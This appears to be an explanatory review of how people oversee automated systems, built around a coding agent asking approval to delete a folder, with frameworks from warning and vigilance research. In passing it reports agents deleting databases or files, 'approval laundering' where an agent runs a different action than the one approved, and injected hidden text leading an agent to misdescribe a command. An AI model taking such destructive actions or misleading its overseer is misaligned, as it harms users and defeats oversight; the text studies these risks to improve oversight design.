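# How people comprehend and act on outputs from automated systems they are meant to oversee

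## What it means to oversee an automated system

Overseeing an automated system means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The practice is much older than present-day artificial intelligence (AI). Pilots oversee autopilots, and operators oversee the control systems of power plants and factories. Radiologists who read scans alongside image-analysis software now have the same duty, as do programmers who hand their work to software agents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

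*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. An overseer monitors by comparing a system's behaviour with a standard, such as a legal rule or a professional norm, and intervenes by correcting an output, halting the process or passing the case to someone else. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority and skill to act, and some action must still be possible. Someone can hold the title of overseer without meeting most of these conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only if it makes a real improvement, for instance by preventing harm.

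Many people oversee automated systems without having sought the role. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that AI agents ask their own users for approval as they run, so the person who wants the task finished is also the person meant to oversee the agent.

### A running example

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write code, edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. Suppose a developer asks one to find out why a program's tests have begun to fail. The agent finds that the disk is full and displays a request for approval before continuing. The request contains a short description ("Clear temporary files"), the command (`rm -rf data/cache`), and a choice between yes and no. The command permanently deletes the folder `data/cache` and everything in it. Most of the contents are temporary, but the deletion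 would do harm if the folder also holds the only copy of last month's measurements, and the developer cannot tell from the request whether it does.

The example is invented, but requests like it are routine. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a prompt with the same parts, plus options to stop asking about commands of that kind or to let an automatic classifier review actions instead of the user. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt. Real agents have also come close to the disaster in the example, or caused it. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had seen an agent ask to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mentions a Replit agent that erased a database, and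 TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a similar allegation against Claude Code.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing afterwards

The developer at the prompt is approving an action before it happens. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this position to a gate, because nothing goes through without the person's approval. A supervisor is more like a switch, because the system proceeds by default and the person can stop or redirect it. An influential scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object. Baum and Laux think this hides a difference in kind. The running example supports their view, since if the developer goes to lunch, an agent that needs approval waits, while a supervised agent deletes the folder.

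Review afterwards means reading logs or results once the system's output has taken effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read records of conversations between students and an AI system and gave feedback on the system's answers. They could influence later answers but could not take back one that a student had already read. Baum and Laux draw the line at whether the output has taken effect, however long that takes. A developer who reads an agent's code before adding it to the shared program can still keep a fault out, but one who learns from the log that the agent has deleted `data/cache` can only restore a backup and forbid such commands in future.

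Forbidding an automated system from taking certain actions in future is a form of oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and found that they began overseeing an agent before it started work, by listing things it must never delete or agreeing on a plan with it. Anthropic has built the planning step into Claude Code. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that the user can approve a whole plan up front and still interrupt later.

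Each arrangement involves a trade-off. Approving every action gives the most control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many actions to approve, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Supervision is faster but depends on the overseer's alertness, which fades. Reviewing overall performance can cover many cases, but it detects harm to individuals late.

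People combine these forms of oversight, and the mix changes over time. Salerno and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents at work, 52.3% that they check the result at the end, and 50.5% that they set limits in advance. A year earlier, the developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues had rarely watched an agent in real time, probably because they gave it short tasks. The mix also varies with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving to supervising. That seems a fair reading, although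 the figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

### What the overseer has to read

The developer in the example might meet five kinds of output in one afternoon, and they make quite different demands.

An automated system might first alert its overseer that the disk is nearly full. An alert has to pull someone away from other work, and that person then has to decide whether it deserves the interruption. The system might then recommend clearing the cache. A recommendation proposes an answer to a question that the overseer could, at least in principle, work out independently, so the overseer's task is to weigh it against their own judgment. A radiologist is in the same position when software gives the probability of a bleed in a brain scan.

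The approval prompt appears before the action happens, so the developer has to predict its effects. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests asking exactly which files the command touches, whether it uses a broad wildcard, whether anyone can undo it, whether it could expose a password or key, and whether a read-only command would yield the same information. In the example, the prompt names the folder but not the files in it, and it doesn't show whether a backup exists. The developer also has to judge whether the action belongs to the task, and 67.3% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said that they are less likely to grant a request that does not. Few developers give every prompt this much thought, and about a third of the respondents said that they skim requests.

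Reviewing a trace, the record of steps and reasons that an agent shows for its work, takes patience. The reader must follow a long account and judge both whether each step was sound and whether the account is true. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce this material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.0% said they check traces or logs, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut this short or skip it.

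The finished work, here the repaired program, comes last. It may contain nothing that points to the fault, and the reader did not write it. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study wanted to change something as small as a font size in code an agent had written, and spent a long time working out how the code fitted together. Others said they had to reread everything after each correction by the agent, because it might have changed other parts too.

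### The four results of a review

Whatever the output, a review ends in one of four ways. If the folder holds the measurements and the developer refuses, the review has caught an error. If the developer approves, it has missed one. If the folder holds nothing of value, a refusal is a false alarm and an approval is a correct acceptance. (Engineers also say "false alarm" of an alert that a machine raises without cause, so it matters whose alarm is meant.)

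Suppose that three overseers each answer 1,000 requests, 20 of which would do harm. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | Careful overseer | Inattentive overseer | Overseer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 19 | 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| Correct acceptances | 970 | 953 | 980 |
| Share of requests approved | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
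| Share of answers that were right | 98.8% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

The careful and the inattentive overseer approve the same share of requests, though the first stops 18 harmful commands and the second stops one. When most requests are fine, good review produces a high approval rate. The rates that companies observe in practice, such as the 93% for Claude Code that Salerno and colleagues cite, therefore cannot by themselves show that overseers are careless. Overall accuracy is hardly a better guide, because the overseer who never reads anything is right 98% of the time.

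### Sensitivity, threshold and base rate

What separates the three is easier to describe with signal detection theory, a body of ideas from psychology and statistics about judgments made on noisy evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to overseers. The theory splits performance in two. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell bad outputs from good ones. The response threshold, which the literature also calls the criterion, is how much evidence of trouble the person needs before objecting. Both come from two proportions, the share of bad outputs that the overseer catches (*H*) and the share of good outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects (*F*):

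sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means the person cannot tell good from bad, and a lower *c* means the person objects more readily. In the table, the careful overseer has a *d′* of about 3.6 and the inattentive one about 0.3.

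Reviewers who are equally good at telling errors from sound outputs can behave very differently. For example, one reviewer might catch 84% of errors and object to 16% of sound outputs, while a colleague catches 98% of errors and objects to half of the sound outputs. Both have a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.0, but the colleague is more willing to object. This example is adapted from a memory test described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on signal detection.

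Telling people to be more careful may just lower their threshold for flagging something as wrong, so they catch more errors but also block more good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a reviewer's accuracy can change because they perceive errors better or because they have become more suspicious, and that the two call for opposite designs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test rewards suspicion if it counts only the errors people catch, and proposes placing true but surprising statements among the false ones.

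The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that a command is harmful, *M* the loss from letting a harmful one through, and *R* the loss from refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*R*, that is, when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *M*). If losing the measurements would be fifty times as bad as a needless refusal, the developer should refuse once the chance of harm passes one in 51, or about 2%, even though some of those refusals will be false alarms.

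The base rate is the proportion of reviewed cases that should be stopped. In the table it is 20 in 1,000, and 18 of the careful overseer's 28 refusals are justified. If it fell to 2 in 1,000 and the overseer's skill and threshold stayed the same, only about 2 of 12 refusals would be justified. The base rate for agents may well be low. Anthropic, using its own model to classify actions, estimated that 0.8% of those agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, and actions both irreversible and unwanted must be rarer still. Rarity also makes overseers hard to assess. Someone who has seen three harmful commands and stopped all three has a perfect score, for which the formula gives an infinite *d′*. A standard correction counts the score as 3.5 out of 4, but three cases are still little evidence of a person's skill.

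Overreliance is accepting outputs that one had reason to reject, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring outputs that one had reason to accept. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people tend to do both, and oversight sometimes introduces errors into correct outputs. The inattentive overseer in the table also does both. Missing one error does not prove overreliance, because the available evidence may not have been enough for anyone to detect it.

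### Four accounts of why overseers fail

Researchers disagree about why overseers let through actions they are meant to stop. People who study warnings and computer security mostly see a failure of communication, in which the message gets lost at some stage before the person acts. They would start by examining the words "Clear temporary files". Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, blame the role itself, because people are bad at watching for long stretches a system that seldom goes wrong. Another account focuses on trust and the time checking takes. A developer with a deadline, whose agent has been right a hundred times, may have decided that looking inside the folder is not worth a minute. Others think the wrong party has been given the duty. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it falls almost entirely on users, while the developers and the organisations that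 deploy the systems have done little to make the job possible.

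## Oversight as communication: the stages between a message and an action

Suppose the developer approves the deletion, and the folder turns out to have contained last month's measurements. Researchers who treat oversight as communication would first ask whether the developer saw the request, read as far as the command, understood what it does, believed that it could do harm, and had a practical way to check what was in the folder. Each problem calls for a different fix, and the agent's makers could make most of these fixes by changing the request. This view is attractive mainly because, if such a diagnosis is usually available, many failures that people blame on inattentive users are design problems with fairly ordinary solutions.

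### Source, channel and receiver

In the simplest models of communication, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, and communication succeeds if the message arrives as the source meant it. Siswandari and Xiong (2015), in *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility*, point out that "channel" covers both the medium, such as a poster or a label, and the sense through which the receiver perceives the message. The source need not be human. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021), a review of how people operate satellites from the ground, lists software, hardware and people as possible sources of an alarm.

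In the running example, the channel is text on a screen and the receiver is the developer. The source is harder to identify. A language model wrote the words "Clear temporary files", the agent's interface displayed them next to the command, and the company behind the agent decided what a request should contain. A misleading description and a missing list of files may therefore need to be fixed by different people.

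Transmission models leave out what happens inside the receiver, and that is where most of the possible failures in the example lie.

### The stages of C-HIP

In 1999, the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues devised the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP, for safety warnings. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes the model as two joined sections. One follows the warning from source to receiver, and the other follows it through a series of stages in the receiver's mind. Much of the evidence for the stages comes from a review of warning research, *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002).

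**Attention switch.** Someone busy with another task has to notice the warning. Large print, strong contrast, colour and borders help, while nearby visual clutter slows people down. Position can also matter a great deal. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet involved in their task.

**Attention maintenance.** The person then has to keep paying attention to the message long enough to take it in. Warnings in outline form hold attention longer than warnings in paragraphs, and more people comply with them. Early diagrams of C-HIP had a single attention stage, which later versions divided into noticing a message and continuing to pay attention to it. The division suits approval prompts well because a prompt that halts the agent is hard to overlook but easy to skim.

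**Comprehension and memory.** The receiver has to work out what the message means, partly from what they already know. Designers often overestimate how well people do this. Siswandari and Xiong showed ten traffic signs to 42 young Korean adults for ten seconds each. Five common signs scored above 97% for correct interpretation, while five unfamiliar British ones, including a warning about people texting while walking, scored below 12%. An American standard requires 85% of the public to understand a safety symbol, and an international one requires 67%.

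For written warnings, Wogalter and colleagues recommend a signal word such as "danger", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and instructions for avoiding it. Explicit consequences work better than vague ones, so "severe lung injury can result" is preferable to "you could be injured". By this standard the request to delete `data/cache` is poor, because it includes a label and a command but not what the developer might lose or how to avoid losing it.

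**Attitudes and beliefs.** People can understand a warning and still not follow it if it conflicts with what they believe. Mont’Alvão and Kim, in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Safety Beliefs about Products and Warnings*, surveyed 282 people in Brazil and the United States. On a scale from 0 to 8, the Americans agreed more strongly that most products sold in their country are safe (4.7 against 3.3) and less strongly that they read the warnings on almost everything they buy (3.8 against 5.9). This fits the idea that people who feel safe don't look for warnings. The evidence is weak because the answers are self-reports, the two groups used different rating scales, and the countries differ in many other ways.

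**Motivation.** The receiver also has to want to act, and effort and inconvenience make that less likely. But people who had been injured by a consumer product, or knew someone who had been, reported stronger intentions to take precautions. The developer who refuses the deletion still has a full disk and failing tests, whereas losing the measurements is only a possibility.

**Behaviour.** The last stage, the action itself, is the hardest to study because researchers can't ethically expose people to real hazards to see who complies. Many instead ask participants what they would do, or test what they remember. As a result, researchers know more about what gets people to notice and understand a warning than about what gets them to act on it.

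Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, add the claim that gives the model its practical force. Any stage can be a bottleneck that stops processing, so a warning can be excellent in every other respect and achieve nothing. Taken literally, this has a simple mathematical form. If *p*₁ is the share of people who notice a warning, *p*₂ the share of those who read it, and so on through understanding, believing and acting, then

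share who act as intended = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

In an invented example, 95% of people notice a warning, 60% of those read it, 90% of those understand it, and 90% pass each of the two remaining stages. The product of these rates is about 42%, which is the share of people who act. Wording that every reader understands would raise that share only to 46%, while getting 90% of those who notice the warning to read it would raise it to 62%. Wogalter and his colleagues do not give this formula, but it reflects the advice designers draw from the model, which is to find the stage that loses the largest share of people before improving anything.

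### Cranor's human in the loop

Lorrie Cranor, a computer security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted C-HIP to her field in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008). Security software depends on people to judge suspicious emails, choose passwords and respond to alerts, and organisations routinely blame those people when something goes wrong. The framework gives designers a way to anticipate such failures and operators a way to find the causes of "human error".

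She begins with the message, which can be one of five types. A warning alerts people to a hazard that calls for immediate action. A notice, such as a privacy policy, gives people information they can use to judge something. A status indicator shows which of a few states a system is in, training teaches people about threats and responses, and a policy sets out rules they must follow. These types overlap. For example, an approval prompt resembles a notice because the agent has not detected a hazard and only supplies material for a judgment, but it interrupts people as a warning does.

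Messages also vary from passive to active. An icon that changes colour is passive because people can easily ignore it. A sound or an animation is more active, and the most active messages prevent people from continuing until they respond. Cranor advises designers to decide how active a message should be by considering how severe the hazard is, how often it comes up, and how much depends on what the person does. Frequent active warnings about minor risks can teach people to ignore serious ones. Later experiments on habituation examine this effect.

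Environmental stimuli and interference can both impede delivery of a message. Environmental stimuli, such as noise, other messages and the person's main task, draw attention away from the message. Interference, which a technical fault or an attacker can cause, prevents the message from arriving as the sender intended. For instance, researchers have shown that a malicious website could make a browser display the padlock icon for a secure connection when there was none. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval prompts, cites work on a similar problem in coding agents called "approval laundering", in which the action the user approves differs from the one the agent carries out.

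Cranor next considers the receiver's personal variables, intentions and capabilities. Personal variables comprise demographic traits, such as age and occupation, and knowledge and experience. Experts follow complicated instructions more easily, but they may also second-guess a warning and wrongly decide that the risk is small. Intentions cover attitudes, beliefs and motivation, including whether people think that they can carry out the recommended action and that it will work. Capabilities are the knowledge, skills and equipment that the action requires. Many password policies fail because hardly anyone can memorise the large number of random-looking strings they require.

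The mental steps come in three pairs:

- Delivery consists of attention switch and attention maintenance.
- Processing consists of comprehension and knowledge acquisition, which means learning what to do about the message. Someone may understand that a website is dangerous without knowing how to respond.
- Application consists of knowledge retention and knowledge transfer. An employee who remembers a lesson about fraudulent emails has retained it, and one who applies it to a suspicious text message has transferred it.

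Behaviour follows, if nothing has gone wrong.

Several of these parts are new. Cranor added capabilities because she had seen security failures in which people were unable to do what the system required. She added interference because computer messages, unlike most warning labels, may face an attacker. Knowledge acquisition, retention and transfer let the framework cover training and policies, whose effects must last until a relevant situation arises. She also rearranged the receiver's part of the diagram to group related ideas, with less emphasis on their order in time.

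### Errors in carrying out an intention

A person can complete all of these steps and still do the wrong thing. Cranor describes how this happens by drawing on two earlier writers on design and error.

Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things*, identified two gaps between people and the devices they use. The gulf of execution is the gap between what someone intends to do and the means the system provides for doing it, as when a user knows that antivirus software needs updating but can't find the menu item. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system has done and what the user can tell about it. Users of Windows XP, for example, had trouble working out which file permissions were in force, so they could not be sure that changing a setting had done what they wanted. The developer in the running example faces both gulfs. They may want to delete everything except the measurements,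 but they can only answer yes or no. If they refuse, they may not be able to tell whether the agent has freed the space in some other way.

The psychologist James Reason divided human errors into mistakes, lapses and slips. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when a developer assumes that anything in a folder called "cache" must be replaceable. A lapse is a forgotten step, as when the developer means to look in the folder after answering a colleague's message but never does. A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, such as pressing the key for yes instead of no. Cranor recommends specific instructions to reduce mistakes, shorter procedures with reminders to reduce lapses, and well-placed, clearly labelled controls to reduce slips.

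She adds that attackers may be able to predict correct behaviour, a danger specific to security. Students who chose pictures of faces as passwords tended to pick attractive faces of their own race, so an attacker who knew a student's race and gender could guess the password more easily. Approvals could be predictable in the same way. If developers habitually allow anything described as temporary, an attacker who can influence an agent's wording could get an action approved by having the agent call it temporary.

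Cranor meant designers to use the framework within a process of four steps:

1. Identify every point at which the system relies on a person for a critical task.
2. Automate those tasks, wholly or partly, where software would do them better or a sensible default would remove the decision.
3. Identify how people might fail at the tasks that remain, using the framework and, where possible, studies of real users.
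4. Mitigate those failures by supporting people better, for example with clearer messages, error checks or training.

The designer then repeats the process. An imperfect automatic tool that seemed unacceptable at first may look better once there is evidence of how badly people do the same job. Automation comes before communication in this list because Cranor, like most warning researchers, regards a warning as a last resort. Whether software should take over overseers' decisions is a separate dispute with its own evidence.

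### Phishing warnings

Cranor's main worked example is phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to collect passwords and other personal details. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) provides the evidence, from a laboratory study of 60 participants who were told that the research was about online shopping. Each participant bought a cheap item from Amazon and another from eBay with their own credit card. After each purchase, they checked their email, where the researchers had placed a fake message among the genuine ones. The fake Amazon message threatened to cancel the order unless the recipient followed a link, which led to a false login page.

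The warning depended on the browser. Firefox dimmed the page and displayed a warning over it. Internet Explorer had two warnings. The active one replaced the page and recommended closing it. The passive one was a small box that appeared beside the loaded page and offered no choices. A control group used older browsers and saw no warning.

| Type of warning | Followed a link | Saw a warning | Read one completely | Understood its meaning | Entered details |
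|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 of 20 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 19 of 20 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 of 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 9 of 10 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 9 |

(The paper's running text puts the number who understood a warning at 27, although its table adds up to 30.)

The passive warning had no measurable benefit. It took up to five seconds to appear, and if people had started typing by then, their keystrokes dismissed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once in this way, and two never saw it. This is a clear failure of attention switch, which studying the users' attitudes to security would not have revealed.

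The active Internet Explorer warning got people's attention but often failed at a later stage. Half of those who saw it thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of Firefox users, probably because Internet Explorer used a similar screen for routine problems with websites' security certificates. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it completely and more likely to ignore it. Trust mattered even more, with a correlation of 0.76 between trusting the warning and obeying it. All but three of the participants who ignored a warning said they had not trusted it. Two of those three reasoned that a site could not be very dangerous if the browser still let them visit it.

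Some people misunderstood the warning but came to no harm. Two participants closed the Internet Explorer warning without reading it, went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times before concluding that the websites were broken. This was a mistake in Reason's terms, but they never reached the false page because the easiest way to get rid of the warning was to close the window. Egelman and colleagues describe this as failing safely. Similarly, 32% of those who heeded a warning were safe even though they still thought the email was genuine and believed their orders would now be cancelled.

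Cranor concluded that Internet Explorer should replace its passive warning with an active one that looked less like the browser's routine messages. She also suggested explaining why a site was suspicious and offering a link to the real site it imitated. Following her four steps, she considered blocking suspicious sites outright, which might be the best option if the software rarely flagged legitimate sites.

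The study grouped participants by the browser they already used, two of the groups had only ten members, and the three warnings differed in several ways at once. These weaknesses make it hard to tell how much of Firefox's success came from its unfamiliar look and how much from the dimmed page. The broader finding that people heed active warnings still holds up outside the laboratory. In *Alice in Warningland*, a later field study of more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use, people continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about phishing and malicious software and a quarter of Chrome's.

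### The deletion request, component by component

The framework applies in the same way to the request to delete `data/cache`. The failures below are guesses, like those a designer would make before testing the prompt on real developers.

| Component | Question | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Is a blocking request the right kind of message? | The agent interrupts in the same way for trivial and irreversible commands. |
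| Environmental stimuli | What else is competing for attention? | The developer is thinking about the failing tests. |
| Interference | Could anything distort the message? | The command runs off the edge of the window, or hidden text in a file has led the agent to describe it misleadingly. |
| Personal characteristics | Who will answer? | The user is an analyst who does not normally work with commands. |
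| Knowledge and experience | What does this person know about the command and the folder? | A colleague put the measurements there, and the developer has never opened the folder. |
| Attitudes and beliefs | Does the developer think the request might be harmful? | The agent's last hundred commands were fine, so this one probably is too. |
| Motivation | Is there a reason to take care? | Refusing delays the repair today, whereas nobody may miss the measurements for weeks. |
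| Capabilities | Can the developer find out what they need to know? | The developer has no access to the backups and cannot check whether a copy exists. |
| Attention switch | Does the developer notice the request? | This seldom fails badly, because the agent waits. |
| Attention maintenance | Does the developer read all of it? | The developer reads "Clear temporary files" and stops before the command. |
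| Comprehension | Does the developer understand what will happen? | The developer assumes that the program can rebuild anything in a cache. |
| Knowledge acquisition | Does the developer know how to respond? | It does not occur to them to have the agent list the files first. |
| Knowledge retention | Does the developer remember the relevant rule? | The team agreed to keep raw data in this folder, and the developer has forgotten. |
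| Knowledge transfer | Does the developer see that a rule applies here? | Training covered commands that wipe a whole disk, and this one looks different. |
| Behaviour: completion | Does the response have the intended effect? | The developer presses the wrong key, or refuses and cannot tell what the agent did instead. |
| Behaviour: predictability | Could someone exploit the developer's habits? | An attacker gets a harmful command through by having the agent call its target temporary. |

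An exercise like this takes little effort and turns up problems a designer might otherwise overlook. Several of the failures have obvious remedies. The interface could put the command above the description, mark irreversible actions differently from others, and offer a third option that lists the folder's contents.

The most important problem in the example, however, is hard to classify. Nothing on the screen shows whether the folder holds the only copy of the measurements. One could call that a failure of comprehension, a lack of capability or a badly chosen message. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* treats it as something new. Requests to approve an agent's actions inherit the known weaknesses of permission screens and security warnings, but the information needed to judge an action may also lie outside the action itself. If the agent has never checked for a backup,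 it has nothing useful to pass on, so someone has to arrange for that check before better wording can help.

### What the framework can and cannot predict

The phishing results give a rough test of whether every stage is necessary. If so, the number of people who acted correctly could not exceed the number who passed any earlier stage. Among Firefox users, 13 read a warning completely and 17 understood its meaning, yet all 20 left the false websites. C-HIP may not require reading every word, since a glance can be enough to get the point, but three people acted correctly without understanding the warning. A blocked stage therefore means that the message was not fully communicated, but whether harm follows depends on what happens when someone acts without understanding.

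That distinction matters for approval prompts. If the developer ignores the request, the agent waits and the measurements are not deleted. But a developer who wants to get rid of the request quickly would naturally press yes, which is the risky option. The Internet Explorer users who could not be bothered to read were safe because their easiest option was the cautious one. A developer who presses no out of impatience keeps the folder but still has a full disk, so the pressure to press yes returns.

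Cranor says that designers can use her framework "much like a checklist", that the relationships between its components are "intentionally vague", and that people may skip or repeat steps. Because the framework is this loose, it yields no numbers. Designers cannot use it to estimate whether poor wording or low motivation will reduce a particular prompt's effectiveness more, or how much a repair will help. A failure can also fall under more than one component. In her analysis of the phishing warnings, Cranor lists users' confusion of a serious warning with routine ones under both intentions and delivery, and their wrong ideas about phishing under both capabilities and processing. This overlap is tolerable in a checklist, since a problem that appears twice is hard to miss, but counting how often oversight fails at each stage would require stricter definitions.

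A more serious worry about the claim that failures of oversight are failures of communication is that it can fit almost any failure, which leaves it with little content. Cranor holds that if someone fails and no message prompted them to act, the lack of a message is probably at least part of the cause. When experts act on their own initiative, she suggests treating their decision as a communication to themselves. A version worth defending is that tracing a failure to a stage and then repairing that stage changes what people do. The comparison between passive and active warnings could have contradicted this version but, within the limits of the study's design, supports it.

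Every warning in the experiment was correct, so a participant who heeded them all would have had a perfect score. Egelman and colleagues could measure how many fake websites people avoided, but not how many genuine ones they would have abandoned if the browser had warned about those too. Without that second figure, nobody can calculate the participants' sensitivity.

Measuring success by whether a message produced "the desired behavior" is a reasonable way to test warnings, because the designer usually knows what people should do. For example, people should leave a blacklisted phishing site. When an agent asks for approval, the right response isn't known in advance. Most requests deserve approval, but the developer reviewing them has to work out which ones. The framework's assumption that someone already knows the right response is usually sound for alerts about known hazards, but often not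 for recommendations, approval prompts and finished work. In those cases, the framework can help identify what stops an overseer from exercising judgment, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether the judgment was good.

### Awareness, motivation and ability

*The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022), a later framework, does not use stages. It reviews research on why people fail to follow experts' security advice, such as using a password manager or installing updates promptly, and identifies three barriers. People may not know about a threat or how to counter it (awareness), may not think acting is worth the trouble (motivation), or may not know when and how to act effectively (ability).

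Besides C-HIP, they drew on a model by the behavioural scientist B. J. Fogg, in which people act when they want to, are able to, and encounter a trigger. Fogg describes three kinds of trigger: a signal reminds people who already have the motivation and ability, a spark supplies motivation, and a facilitator makes the action easier. The request to delete `data/cache` is only a signal, so it works best for a developer who is already inclined to check and knows how. A line stating that the folder contains files with no backup would be a spark for someone in a hurry, and a button that lists the files would be a facilitator.

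The three barriers are easier to remember than Cranor's long list, and considering all three makes designers less likely to treat one weakness as the whole problem. Das and colleagues found that many interventions had overcome at least one barrier but relatively few addressed all three, which they think partly explains why so few people follow the advice. For instance, teaching developers about destructive commands would do little to help those who have no time to inspect a folder.

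The simpler scheme, however, omits too much detail for diagnosing a particular failure. It does not separately account for interference or for someone who notices a message but stops reading halfway. Das and colleagues also concentrate on threats from third parties and often assume that the service provider can be trusted. An overseer cannot assume this, because the system sending the message is the one whose conduct the overseer must judge. Cranor's framework does include deception, although she had outside attackers in mind.

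All of these accounts also treat the person mainly as someone who receives a message and responds. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) instead represents the person and the machine as coupled control loops, each adjusting to the other. That is closer to how a good developer handles the deletion request, asking the agent what is in the folder before deciding. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe overseers as searching for evidence of trouble in logs, telemetry and the system's estimates of its own uncertainty. Someone supervising an agent may receive no message when it goes wrong. Cranor would advise designers to consider adding an alert, but they can do that only for faults the system can detect, so the supervisor has to keep watching for the rest.

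## Why watching reliable automation is hard

Suppose every line of the coding agent's log is accurate and legible, and the developer understands all of it. The developer watches the log while the agent runs, ready to stop it if something goes wrong, which happens perhaps once a week. Human-factors researchers would still expect this arrangement to fail, because someone overseeing a system that is nearly always right spends hours with nothing to notice and loses the practice they would need in an emergency.

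### The clock test

The research began with wartime radar. British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a patrol went on. They had extensive training and good reason to pay attention, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out what was going wrong.

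Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, reduced monitoring to its essentials. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes a pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

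Participants missed about 16% of the skips in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. A telephone message urging people to try harder also improved it sharply, but warning them to expect more skips at a certain point had no effect. Later studies found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

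An overseer who catches nearly three skips in four is still useful, but Mackworth's participants had an easy version of the job. They knew what a skip looked like, and one occurred every couple of minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a smaller share of signals as signals become rarer, and a smaller share still when they don't know where to look. Someone supervising an agent faces both difficulties.

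### Depleted or disengaged?

A falling detection rate could mean that people become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, or more reluctant to report one. In signal detection theory, the first is a fall in sensitivity and the second is a rise in the threshold. Many experiments suggest that the threshold rises. People may start out expecting too many signals and adjust as they learn how few there are. A 1978 analysis found that this explanation fitted the results of 30 published studies. The adjustment would be sensible, since an overseer who learns that harmful commands are rare should want more evidence before objecting to one.

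Lost sensitivity and greater caution are hard to tell apart because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. If someone's detection rate falls from 90% to 80% while their false-alarm rate stays at 1%, *d′* drops from 3.6 to 3.2, which suggests lost sensitivity. But greater caution could produce the same figures, because the false-alarm rate was already too low to fall much. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, adds that people may sometimes stop attending to the display without any change in sensitivity or caution. It concludes that no single explanation will cover every case.

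Researchers also disagree about the cause. According to the depletion account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest restores. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) supported this view by measuring workload and stress in two vigilance tasks, one designed to make people respond mindlessly. Participants found both demanding and stressful, which would be surprising if their minds had merely gone idle. According to the disengagement account, the resource stays the same, but people gradually shift it to daydreams or other concerns because the task is so unrewarding.

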